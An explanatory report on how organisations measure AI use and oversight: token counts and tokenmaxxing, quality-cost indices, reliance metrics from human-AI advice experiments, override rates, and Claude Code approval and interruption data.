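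How widespread AI use appears also depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses. When the veteran engineer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow, Google answered that 40,000 of its engineers used agents every week. Yegge replied with a threshold of four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both could be right, because a few people account for most of the use. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users used 79% of the tokens. For tracking adoption, the researchers suggest reporting how many people use agents each week and what share use them on most working days, neither of which grows when an agent sends more text.

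### Quality against cost

Whether people who use more tokens get better results is a separate question, and answering it requires someone to grade the results. Imai and colleagues did this for four tasks, and compared the quality of each result with the cost of the conversation behind it. They defined the cost as

C = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

The AI's tokens count half as much as the user's because reading is usually quicker than writing. If a user writes 300 tokens and the AI produces 2,000, the interaction cost is 1,300. This measure is meant to estimate the user's effort, so it leaves out most of what made the leaderboard totals so large, such as text that an agent repeatedly sends to the model.

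The researchers then combined quality and cost in one index,

P = z(Q) − z(C)

where Q is the quality of the result. A z-score is the distance of a value from the average, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). It puts a quality grade and a number of tokens on the same scale. Suppose that travel plans have an average grade of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and an average cost of 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 4,000.

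| Session | Grade | Cost | z(Q) | z(C) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent plan, little interaction | 5 | 1,000 | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| Excellent plan, a lot of interaction | 5 | 13,000 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Poor plan, little interaction | 2 | 1,000 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

An excellent plan that took a lot of work gets the same score as a poor one that took very little. That might be acceptable for a weekend trip, but hardly for a contract. Imai and colleagues report that their main findings hold when they weight quality and interaction cost differently, but an employer who ranked people this way would still have to choose a weighting.

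Three of the tasks were planning a trip (112 sessions), analysing a table of data (69) and writing the related-work section of a research paper (47). These sessions came from an existing collection in which people worked with AI agents, and the main analysis used the 184 of these that ended in a finished product. For the fourth task, 42 university students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large set of chatbot conversations and present the result as a chart.

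A language model graded each product from 1 to 5. To check its grades, two of the researchers graded all 42 charts and 20 sessions from each of the other tasks. Their scores correlated with the model's at 0.74 for the charts and 0.68 for the rest, compared with 0.81 between the two researchers. This agreement is good enough for comparing groups of sessions, but less so for judging one person. The model that graded travel plans had only the request and the finished plan, so a plan with a plausible but invented flight number could have received full marks.

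Among the top-rated travel plans, token use ranged from 854 to 60,324, about a 70-fold difference. Some of that difference may come from the trips themselves, since two weeks in five cities take more planning than a weekend in one. Still, the amount of interaction was a poor guide to quality, and how the two were related depended on the task.

| Task | Correlation between quality and cost |
|---|---|
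| Writing a related-work section | +0.55 |
| Planning a trip | +0.27 |
| Analysing a table | −0.13 |
| Making a chart | −0.48 |

A correlation of +1 would mean that the longer session always had the better result, and −1 that it always had the worse one. Longer sessions went with better related-work sections, perhaps because each round added papers or improved the synthesis, but with worse charts. This doesn't show that stopping earlier would have improved the charts, because a student whose code keeps failing will write more and also tend to end up with a worse chart. Still, a leaderboard that ranked these students by tokens would tend to put the better writers near the top and the better chart-makers near the bottom.

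Counting messages instead of tokens would not have helped. When Imai and colleagues replaced weighted tokens with the number of turns or the user's tokens alone, the rankings by P stayed similar, with correlations of at least 0.70. Some similarity is expected with any cost measure, because every version uses the same quality grade. Every version also measures only what happened in the chat. The researchers acknowledge that tokens do not directly measure attention or the effort of checking whether an answer is correct, such as the careful manager's half hour with the contract.

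The study also treats follow-up questions differently from the AI Fluency Index. Users in the quarter of sessions with the lowest P followed up about twice as often as those in the top quarter (6.0 times against 3.1 per session) and corrected misunderstandings almost four times as often. Anthropic would probably count much of this as iteration, a sign of fluency, whereas Imai and colleagues see it as work that the AI has left to the user. Both interpretations need care because P subtracts the length of the conversation, so low-scoring sessions are longer by construction and will contain more of most things.

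Students with longer sessions were also more confident in their charts, even after the researchers controlled for quality (a correlation of +0.41). People may take their own effort as a sign that the result is good.

### What a high count can mean

Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks of ordinary work. The company had set no target for token use, so the results show what the count measures when people have little reason to inflate it. The researchers measured output by counting commits, which are saved changes to the code.

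In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. Most of the variation in token use was between engineers, and the same people tended to stay near the top throughout. Five-week totals ranked engineers consistently, with an estimated reliability of 0.87. The token count was therefore a fairly reliable measure of how much someone used agents, but a poor measure of how much code they produced.

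The token count can rise without any change in the work. The median request to an agent sent about 400 times as many tokens as came back, mostly earlier context, so a long session uses many tokens even if each new instruction is short. Weeks in which engineers used a newly released model had about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) gave agents equally difficult problems in different languages and found that the agents were most efficient in Python. In other languages, agents used some of the extra tokens revising solutions that already passed every test and some repeatedly failing to get the code to run, so a high count can mean that an agent is stuck.

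It can also mean that someone is doing useful work that doesn't show up in commits. The researchers estimate that up to two fifths of token use at JetBrains did not vary with the number of commits. In a separate survey, technical staff reported using coding agents for non-coding work, such as research or planning, in 89% of their evaluations. One respondent had fixed a bug in a system whose code they hadn't known beforehand. Others complained of plausible but wrong output that wasted their time. The token count can be the same for a prototype that settles a design question and for an answer that the engineer throws away.

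JetBrains is an unusual company because it builds AI coding tools, so some of the recorded use may have been testing. Commits also don't measure the quality of code. But the weak link between tokens and output also appears outside JetBrains. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that ten times the spending was associated with about 30% to 35% more output in their data, and with 40% to 100% more in three earlier sources.

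In *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares tokens to lines of code, which software companies once used to measure programmers' productivity. Tokens are, if anything, a worse measure, because they count what the company paid for rather than what the programmer produced.

Gaming then removes most of what the count did measure. At Meta, some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. With almost no effort, they could easily overtake colleagues who used AI only when it helped. The top of the ranking therefore mixes heavy users with people inflating their totals, and the two groups can't be told apart by the count alone. Gaming also hides people who rarely use AI. The Amazon employee who cheated after a warning about low use was the kind of person an adoption count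 is supposed to find, but after cheating would have looked like a regular user. This is an example of Goodhart's law, but the count was a weak measure even before people gamed it, so closing a leaderboard solves only part of the problem.

It is also expensive. At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses, the top Meta user's 281 billion tokens would have cost $1.4 million. The real bill was probably lower, since AI companies usually charge less for repeated context. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting employees' AI use. Such limits control spending, but the number of tokens saved doesn't show whether employees gave up pointless tasks or useful ones.

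### Cost per merged change

One proposed replacement is to divide the cost of AI by the amount of code it helps to deliver. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it. Unblocked, a vendor that promotes the measure, defines it as

cost per merged change = total AI cost / number of changes that merged and survived

A change survives if nobody reverses or substantially rewrites it within a set period. This measure improves on counting tokens because leaving an agent running overnight worsens an employee's score, and code that colleagues soon have to undo earns no credit.

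But the measure shares the main weakness of the token count, because its numerator is still token use. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on pull requests, so they tested a similar measure, tokens per commit. In weeks when an engineer made twice their usual number of commits, they used only about 1.2 times their usual tokens. Tokens per commit were therefore 40% below normal (1.2 / 2 = 0.6), so the engineer appeared more efficient just because they made more commits that week. A new model that uses 45% more tokens for the same work makes everyone appear less efficient. And of the 34 engineers with the highest tokens per commit in odd-numbered weeks, only 17 were still in the top tenth in even-numbered weeks, which makes it risky to single out anyone as wasteful.

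The ratio is also misleading when work with AI doesn't lead to a merged change, or when a merged change was made without AI. An engineer who spends a week using an agent to investigate a design, and rightly concludes that the company should not build it, has a large cost and no merged changes to divide it by. A colleague who writes small fixes by hand has an excellent ratio without using AI.

This makes comparisons between heavy and light users hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues cite data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. The heaviest tenth of users made nearly three times as many pull requests per week as the lightest tenth, but each merged pull request cost about 300 times as much. The heaviest users may be wasting enormous amounts of money, or they may be using agents for harder problems and for work that never becomes a pull request.

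Rewarding a low cost per change would create new ways to cheat. For example, an engineer who spends $300 on three changes could cut her cost per change from $100 to $50 by splitting the same work into six. Targets for the number of changes have a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues describe a company that ordered its engineers to double their merged pull requests. The number of merged pull requests rose 2.09-fold, but spending on AI rose at least 20-fold, so AI spending per pull request rose more than ninefold.

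Checking is probably the most worrying thing to discourage. If an engineer pays $60 for an agent to write a change and $40 for it to test the code and look for mistakes, skipping this checking cuts her cost per change by 40%. She loses credit only if a serious error is found before the survival period ends, and a security flaw could easily stay hidden for longer.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend comparing what engineers spend on similar tasks and linking that spending to each task's outcome. This would require companies to record which task each AI session was for. JetBrains had logs of 3.1 million requests to agents, which included the time, model and token count of each request but not its purpose.

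## Agreement with AI advice: three reliance experiments reanalysed

Logs of tokens and messages rarely show whether a person was right to follow the AI. Experiments on AI advice can show this, because the researchers know the correct answer to every question. In the usual design, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. The simplest measure is how often the final answer matches the AI's. An employer could also measure this without knowing the correct answers, which makes it an attractive proxy for how well people use advice.

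Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether each of 100 contracts lets the customer cancel early. An AI answers the same question. Before the reviewer sees the AI's answers, the results are as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 54 | 12 |
| Reviewer wrong | 24 | 10 |

The reviewer alone scores 66 and the AI alone 78. Each contract has only two possible answers, so they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens on 36 contracts.

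Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, both start from this position and switch to the AI's answer in 24 of the 36 disagreements, so each ends up agreeing with the AI on 88 of the 100 contracts. Ana switches in exactly the 24 cases where the AI is right, and scores 54 + 24 + 12 = 90. Ben switches in 16 of those 24 cases, but also in 8 of the 12 where his own answer was right. He scores 54 + 16 + 4 = 74, less than the 78 he would have scored by copying the AI every time.

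### Six measures of reliance

Researchers use several measures to describe this behaviour.

| Measure | Definition | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Share of all final answers that match the AI's | 88% | 88% |
| Switch fraction | Share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer | 67% | 67% |
| Over-reliance | Share of the AI's wrong answers that the person ends up giving | 45% | 82% |
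| Under-reliance | Share of the AI's correct answers that the person rejects | 0% | 10% |
| Relative AI reliance | Share of cases in which the person switches, when only the AI was right at first | 100% | 67% |
| Relative self-reliance | Share of cases in which the person keeps their answer, when only they were right at first | 100% | 33% |

The agreement and switch fractions are the same for both reviewers because neither depends on who was right. The over-reliance score does differ between them, but Ana's 45% is surprisingly bad given that she never gave up a correct answer. It comes entirely from the 10 contracts, out of the 22 the AI got wrong, that she also got wrong from the start.

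Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the last two measures to deal with this problem. They argue that we can't tell whether someone relied on the AI if she already had the same answer. It also matters ethically whether the AI talked a doctor out of a correct diagnosis or the doctor would have missed the cancer anyway. Their measures therefore use only cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

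relative AI reliance = switches to the AI when only the AI was right / all cases when only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = own answers kept when only the person was right / all cases when only the person was right

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance mean little on their own. A person who always switches to the AI's advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a person who never switches scores the reverse.

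If someone switches at the same rate s whoever is right, their relative AI reliance is s and their relative self-reliance is 1 − s, so the two add up to 1. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, use this sum to check whether people are telling good advice from bad. Ben's scores add up to 1 (67% + 33%), so he could have done equally well by switching at random two-thirds of the time. Ana's add up to 2, the maximum. Among people who answered test questions and then discussed them with a chatbot, Riedl and Weidmann found a sum of 1.47, based on 1,395 disagreements.

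The same test suggests a different reading of one of Schemmer and colleagues' own results. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Each person saw 16 reviews, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who got only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice fairly well. But the two figures add up to just over 100%, because these participants switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (28% of cases) as when it was right (30%). They mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong, and their accuracy fell slightly, from 55.5% to 53.9%.

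Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was 38.9% and their relative self-reliance was 69.5%, for a total of 108.4%. Their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. The explanations may have helped people recognise good advice slightly better.

In other experiments, explanations seem to have mainly changed how often people followed the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations using examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that pointed to features of the case, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A researcher who reported only relative AI reliance would have concluded that examples help.

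If an AI is usually right, people can also raise a single score for "appropriate reliance" just by following its advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points with one kind of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

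### Three schools, three labels

Researchers don't agree on what to call these outcomes. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found three views. Ten studies take the traditional view and measure whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Another ten take Schemmer and colleagues' "appropriateness" view and count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Two take the "dominance" view and measure whether the AI's influence on people helps or harms them.

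| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The top row covers the 10 contracts that Ana and the AI both got wrong. In the traditional view, she over-relied on the AI in all ten. In the appropriateness view, we can't learn anything about her reliance from these cases, because the AI didn't change her mind. That is a reasonable argument, but an AI that confirms a wrong answer may stop the reviewer from taking a second look. This matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether people catch the AI's errors.

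The middle row may be even more confusing. A reviewer who corrects her mistake thanks to the AI has used it as intended, but under the dominance view this counts as "beneficial over-reliance".

Because of these choices, two studies could report over-reliance of 22% and 82% for people who behaved identically. Ben's over-reliance is 82% in the traditional view (18 of the AI's 22 errors) and 67% if we count only initial disagreements in which he was right (8 of 12). A formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same 8 cases by all 36 disagreements, which gives 22%.

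### How much people rely, and when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definitions can also contradict each other. Ben seems to have followed the AI too little, because he scored lower than it did, and also too much, because he accepted most of its wrong answers.

Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose the cases. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the human's:

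γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ human's answer)

In the contract example, this equals the switch fraction. To find out how much a given reliance level lowers the score, Guo and colleagues compare the person's actual score, B, with three other scores.

- The rational baseline, R₀, is the score from always following the human or always following the AI, whichever is better.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the best average score anyone could expect by choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the information available to them.
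- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best score such an ideal judge could expect if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. She would rank the cases by how much better the AI's answer was likely to be, and follow the AI from the top of the list until she had used up her quota.

The gap between R and R₀ is the most that people can gain by combining the two sets of answers. Guo and colleagues express both kinds of loss as a share of that gap:

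reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

For the contracts, R₀ is 78, the AI's score. An ideal judge, who could always tell which answer was right, would score 90, because both answers were wrong on the other 10 contracts. The possible gain is therefore 12.

Ana and Ben each followed the AI in 24 of the 36 disagreements, the same number as the ideal judge would, so Rᵐ is also 90 and neither has any reliance loss. Ana has no discrimination loss either. Ben's is (90 − 74) / 12 = 1.33, so he lost everything he could have gained from combining the answers and a third as much again. Advising him to trust the AI more, or less, would not help him recognise when it is right.

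Cleo, a third reviewer, follows the AI in 30 of the 36 disagreements, 21 where it is right and 9 where it is wrong. She scores 54 + 21 + 3 = 78. An ideal judge who had to follow the AI 30 times would accept all 24 of its correct answers and only 6 wrong ones, and score 84. Cleo's reliance loss is (90 − 84) / 12 = 0.5, and her discrimination loss is (84 − 78) / 12 = 0.5. A reviewer who always copied the AI would also score 78, but all of his loss would be reliance loss. Cleo could use help recognising the AI's mistakes, while the copier first has to start using his own judgement.

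Guo and colleagues measure losses in points because relying on the AI too much or too little sometimes doesn't reduce performance. If the person and the AI are both guessing, for example, it makes no difference whether the person follows the AI. Comparing only the reliance rates would make a large deviation look like a serious problem even when it does no harm.

### The three reanalyses

Guo and colleagues applied this framework to three earlier experiments, all of which used systems much simpler than today's chatbots.

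In 2019, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different amounts of help from an AI. They concluded that people did better, and accepted the AI's verdict more often, when they got more information from it. People did best when they saw the verdict together with the AI's accuracy.

Guo and colleagues found that in every condition they analysed, people would have scored higher by copying the AI. Participants rarely accepted its advice. At that rate, they would have scored below the AI even if they had chosen the best cases in which to accept it. Combining human and AI judgments could add very little, since the rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. The experiment could show how to get people to follow a more accurate AI, but it was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. Agreement with the AI was a fairly good proxy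 for performance here because the AI was so much better than the people.

The reanalysis also suggests why showing the AI's accuracy worked better than highlighting the words behind its verdict. Reliance loss was similar in both conditions, but discrimination loss was lower when people knew the accuracy. This is a little hard to explain, because the accuracy figure is the same for every review, so it doesn't directly show which verdicts to doubt. The possible gain was also very small, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimates.

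Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing an AI about as accurate as the participants. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part of that experiment that used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had found that people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but that explaining the AI's answers did not improve their performance further. They suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much.

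People followed the AI more often than the ideal judge would have, but this lowered their scores very little. Rᵐ was very close to R in all conditions. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, so people lost points mainly by following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting their general level of trust.

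Riedl and Weidmann later analysed the same data with a different method and found a similar problem. On the LSAT questions, people alone were right 58.2% of the time, the AI 65.0%, and people with the AI 69.3%. Someone who took the AI's answer whenever it was correct, and otherwise answered like a typical person working alone, would have scored 85.5%. The participants therefore achieved only 21% of the possible gain over the AI:

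(69.3 − 65.0) / (85.5 − 65.0) = 0.21

People working with the AI scored 24.7 percentage points higher than people working alone on questions the AI got right, and 14.2 points lower on questions it got wrong. Their advantage over the AI may be specific to these 20 questions. When Riedl and Weidmann allowed for results varying with the choice of questions, they estimated the advantage at 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9.

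Participants also differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in how good their judgement was. An employee who defers a lot will look skilled when the AI is accurate and careless when it isn't, even if she behaves the same way both times. A company that ranks its staff by their accuracy with one AI model could therefore get a different ranking with another.

In the third experiment, from 2021, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's assessment with the question, while others made their own prediction first and could then revise it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In Guo and colleagues' main analysis, people who answered first relied on the AI at closer to the ideal rate but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. In an appendix, Guo and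 colleagues repeat the analysis with a cruder benchmark and describe the opposite result for reliance, with less reliance loss among people who saw the AI's assessment immediately. It is therefore unclear whether answering first helped.

Participants gave each prediction both as a probability and as a yes or no. Guo and colleagues conclude that people were better at the probability task, but that may partly be an effect of the scoring rule, which was

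score = 1 − (answer − outcome)²

with 1 for re-arrest and 0 for no re-arrest. Suppose a participant correctly thinks that a defendant has a 60% chance of re-arrest. If she answers "60%", she can expect a score of 0.76, but if she has to say yes or no, the best she can expect is 0.60, even though she knows exactly as much. A stronger piece of evidence is that people with the AI beat people without it in the probability task but not in the yes-or-no task. Some participants may have learned something from the AI that changed their estimate from, say, 80% to 60%, which a count of yes-or-no agreement would have missed.

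### Objections to the framework

The benchmark depends on how much a person could have known, which is hard to estimate. In the contract example, we assumed that an ideal judge could always tell who was right. Suppose instead that nothing in the contracts shows which answer is better. The AI is right in 24 of the 36 disagreements, so the best policy is to follow it every time. Schemmer and colleagues make the same point about errors with no recognisable pattern. The ideal reliance level is then 100%, and Ben, at 67%, under-relies. Combining the answers would also gain nothing, so both loss formulas would divide by zero.

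Now suppose that the type of contract partly indicates whether the AI is right. In 20 of the disagreements the contract is a standard form, and the AI is right about 18 of them. The other 16 contracts have unusual clauses, and the AI is right about only 6. An ideal judge would follow the AI on the standard forms and the reviewer on the rest. She would score 54 + 18 + 10 = 82 with a reliance level of 56%, so Ben, still at 67%, now over-relies. Whether the same reliance level is too high, too low or right therefore depends on what the reviewer could have noticed.

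Guo and colleagues deal with this by estimating an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark. For the upper limit, they treat the experimental data as the complete truth. When every case is different, this gives the ideal judge hindsight that no real person has. For the lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and check the result on separate data. The three reanalyses use the upper limit, which could exaggerate how much people lost through poor discrimination. But discrimination loss was also the main problem in the LSAT task when measured against the lower limit, so that finding is fairly robust.

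The framework also requires an estimate of what the person would have answered without the AI. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a design with several steps, in which participants usually gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Asking for this answer may change what people do next. Someone who has just answered "yes" may defend that answer, or may think harder about the question. At work, people often see the AI's draft before they have formed an opinion, so results from these experiments may not apply there.

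Bansal and colleagues instead compared different people with and without the AI. Participants who had the AI gave no first answer of their own, so Guo and colleagues have to use the range of answers that people gave alone. This design prevents a first answer from influencing the final one, but nobody can tell whether the AI changed a particular person's mind.

Another common objection is that the participants aren't professionals. In 20 of the 22 studies they were lay people, mostly crowd workers. Crowd workers who judge hotel reviews for a few euros have less knowledge and less at stake than a lawyer checking a contract, and may put in less effort. About a third of the studies also used a simulated AI.

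Still, experts have similar difficulties. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which radiologists received assessments from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. They moved towards its assessments, but on average they became no more accurate. The AI helped when it was confident, especially that a patient was healthy, and made the radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain. The researcher says they gave the AI too little weight overall, which means their reliance level was too low. The drop in accuracy when the AI was uncertain also suggests a problem with discrimination.

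Finally, the framework assumes that people choose between two answers. This suits a yes-or-no question but not a contract summary, which a manager can rewrite, extend or combine with her own notes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI output often has no single correct version. An evaluator could apply these measures to a contract summary by breaking it into separate claims and asking about each one, but would still miss any clauses that neither the manager nor the AI mentioned.

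### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on complementary performance. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To make the results comparable, it uses Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

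People working with AI did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When it was to identify birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

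Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits with discrimination loss, since a person who can't tell a fake review from a real one will also struggle to tell a wrong verdict from a right one. The AI's strength may also be part of the explanation. When the AI is much better than the person, as in Lai and Tan's experiment, the person has less to gain and more to lose by overruling it.

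The type of task also mattered. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between set options (g = −0.27), but slightly better when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The latter result comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, so the analysis provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

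These experiments may underestimate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 questions and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 told participants the correct answers during the task. Without that feedback, Ben cannot discover that a third of his switches were mistakes.

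Studies with feedback tended to have better joint results (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without it), but the difference was uncertain. It was larger when the AI explained its answers. In those studies, g was 0.30 with feedback, though the interval included zero, and clearly negative without it, at −0.31. No study had compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so something else about these experiments could be the cause. Feedback is easier to give in an experiment than at work, where a missed clause may not cause trouble for years.

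Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 26, 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is more negative than in 2024, but the intervals overlap, and removing outliers brings it to −0.20.

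Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came with a score for the AI alone, so the rest can't show complementary performance. The agents may also have missed or misread studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of which used models that are now well behind the best.

Riedl and Weidmann's main experiment is more encouraging. It used data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and in conversation with one of two older models. Working with GPT-4o improved their results by an estimated 24 percentage points. Working with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B improved them by an estimated 16 points, even though that model alone scored lower than the average person. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, whereas Bansal and colleagues' participants,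 who received fixed advice, did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

A conversation may let people combine partial knowledge in a way that a fixed answer doesn't, but some of the apparent gain from working together could come from the AI doing better in conversation than it did in a standard test. Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as unsolvable for the AI if the AI answered it correctly no more than half the time in that test, so the model may well have given some participants the correct answer. A different prompt can also get a better answer from the same model.

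## Approval and override rates: supervising AI agents and automated decisions

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a company whose staff supervise an AI usually doesn't know the right answers. But its records show what share of the AI's outputs the staff approved, what share they changed or rejected (the override rate), how often they interrupted the AI while it was working, and how long they spent on each decision.

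Companies understandably take these figures as evidence that oversight works. An override shows that the reviewer was able to disagree with the AI and did so at least once, and an interruption suggests that someone was watching. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each file probably isn't reading it. Very bad figures are therefore a good reason to worry, but it is much less clear that good figures mean oversight is working.

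### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an AI pays or refuses 1,000 insurance claims and gets 10 wrong. Dora overrides exactly those 10 decisions, while Emil overrides 10 at random. Each of Emil's overrides has a 1% chance of correcting an error, so he catches 0.1 errors on average.

| | Override rate | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
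| Dora | 1% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Emil | 1% | 0.1 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| No reviewer | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Emil leaves almost twice as many wrong decisions as the AI would have made without him, but his override rate is the same as Dora's. The general formula is

override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, h is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides (the hit rate), and f is the share of correct decisions that she overrides (the false-alarm rate). Dora's hit rate is 100% and her false-alarm rate is 0%, while both of Emil's are 1%. An employer who knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns.

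When errors are rare, most overrides are false alarms, even for a good reviewer. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions has an override rate of 2.8%, and about 71% of those overrides are mistakes.

The right override rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the insurer switches to a model that makes 2 errors in 1,000 decisions, Dora's rate drops from 1% to 0.2%, although she is as careful as before. If her employer expected her to keep it at 1%, she would have to overturn eight correct decisions in every 1,000.

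The insurer could instead have someone carefully recheck a sample of approved decisions. This is a much better measure, but it takes a lot of work when errors are rare. Emil approves 990 decisions, about 10 of which are wrong. If a supervisor rechecks 100 of the 990, she has roughly a one in three chance of finding no errors.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The same difficulty arises with AI agents such as Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise it. At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action, such as running a command. Users could turn on automatic approval instead, and could interrupt Claude while it was working.

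Among people who signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

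Anthropic argues that the rise in interruptions is a sign that the rise in automatic approval reflects a change of strategy, rather than people growing careless because the agent is usually right. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop Claude halfway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. People often supervise each other this way. A senior lawyer, for example, doesn't approve a junior colleague's contract sentence by sentence.

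Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but interruptions could become more common without anyone watching more closely. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they use automatic approval, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. If automatic approval then goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, as Anthropic found. This would fit a change of strategy, because users who no longer see permission prompts have to correct Claude in some other way, but it wouldn't show that the new strategy catches as many errors as the old one.

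The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they needed (5%). The largest group includes both users who caught a mistake and users who added something they had forgotten to say at the start.

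Experienced users may also differ from new ones in other ways. Anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five sessions a day. People who use an agent that much were probably unusual from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input. It also notes that new users start with manual approval by default, so some of the shift may just be people changing a setting to suit them.

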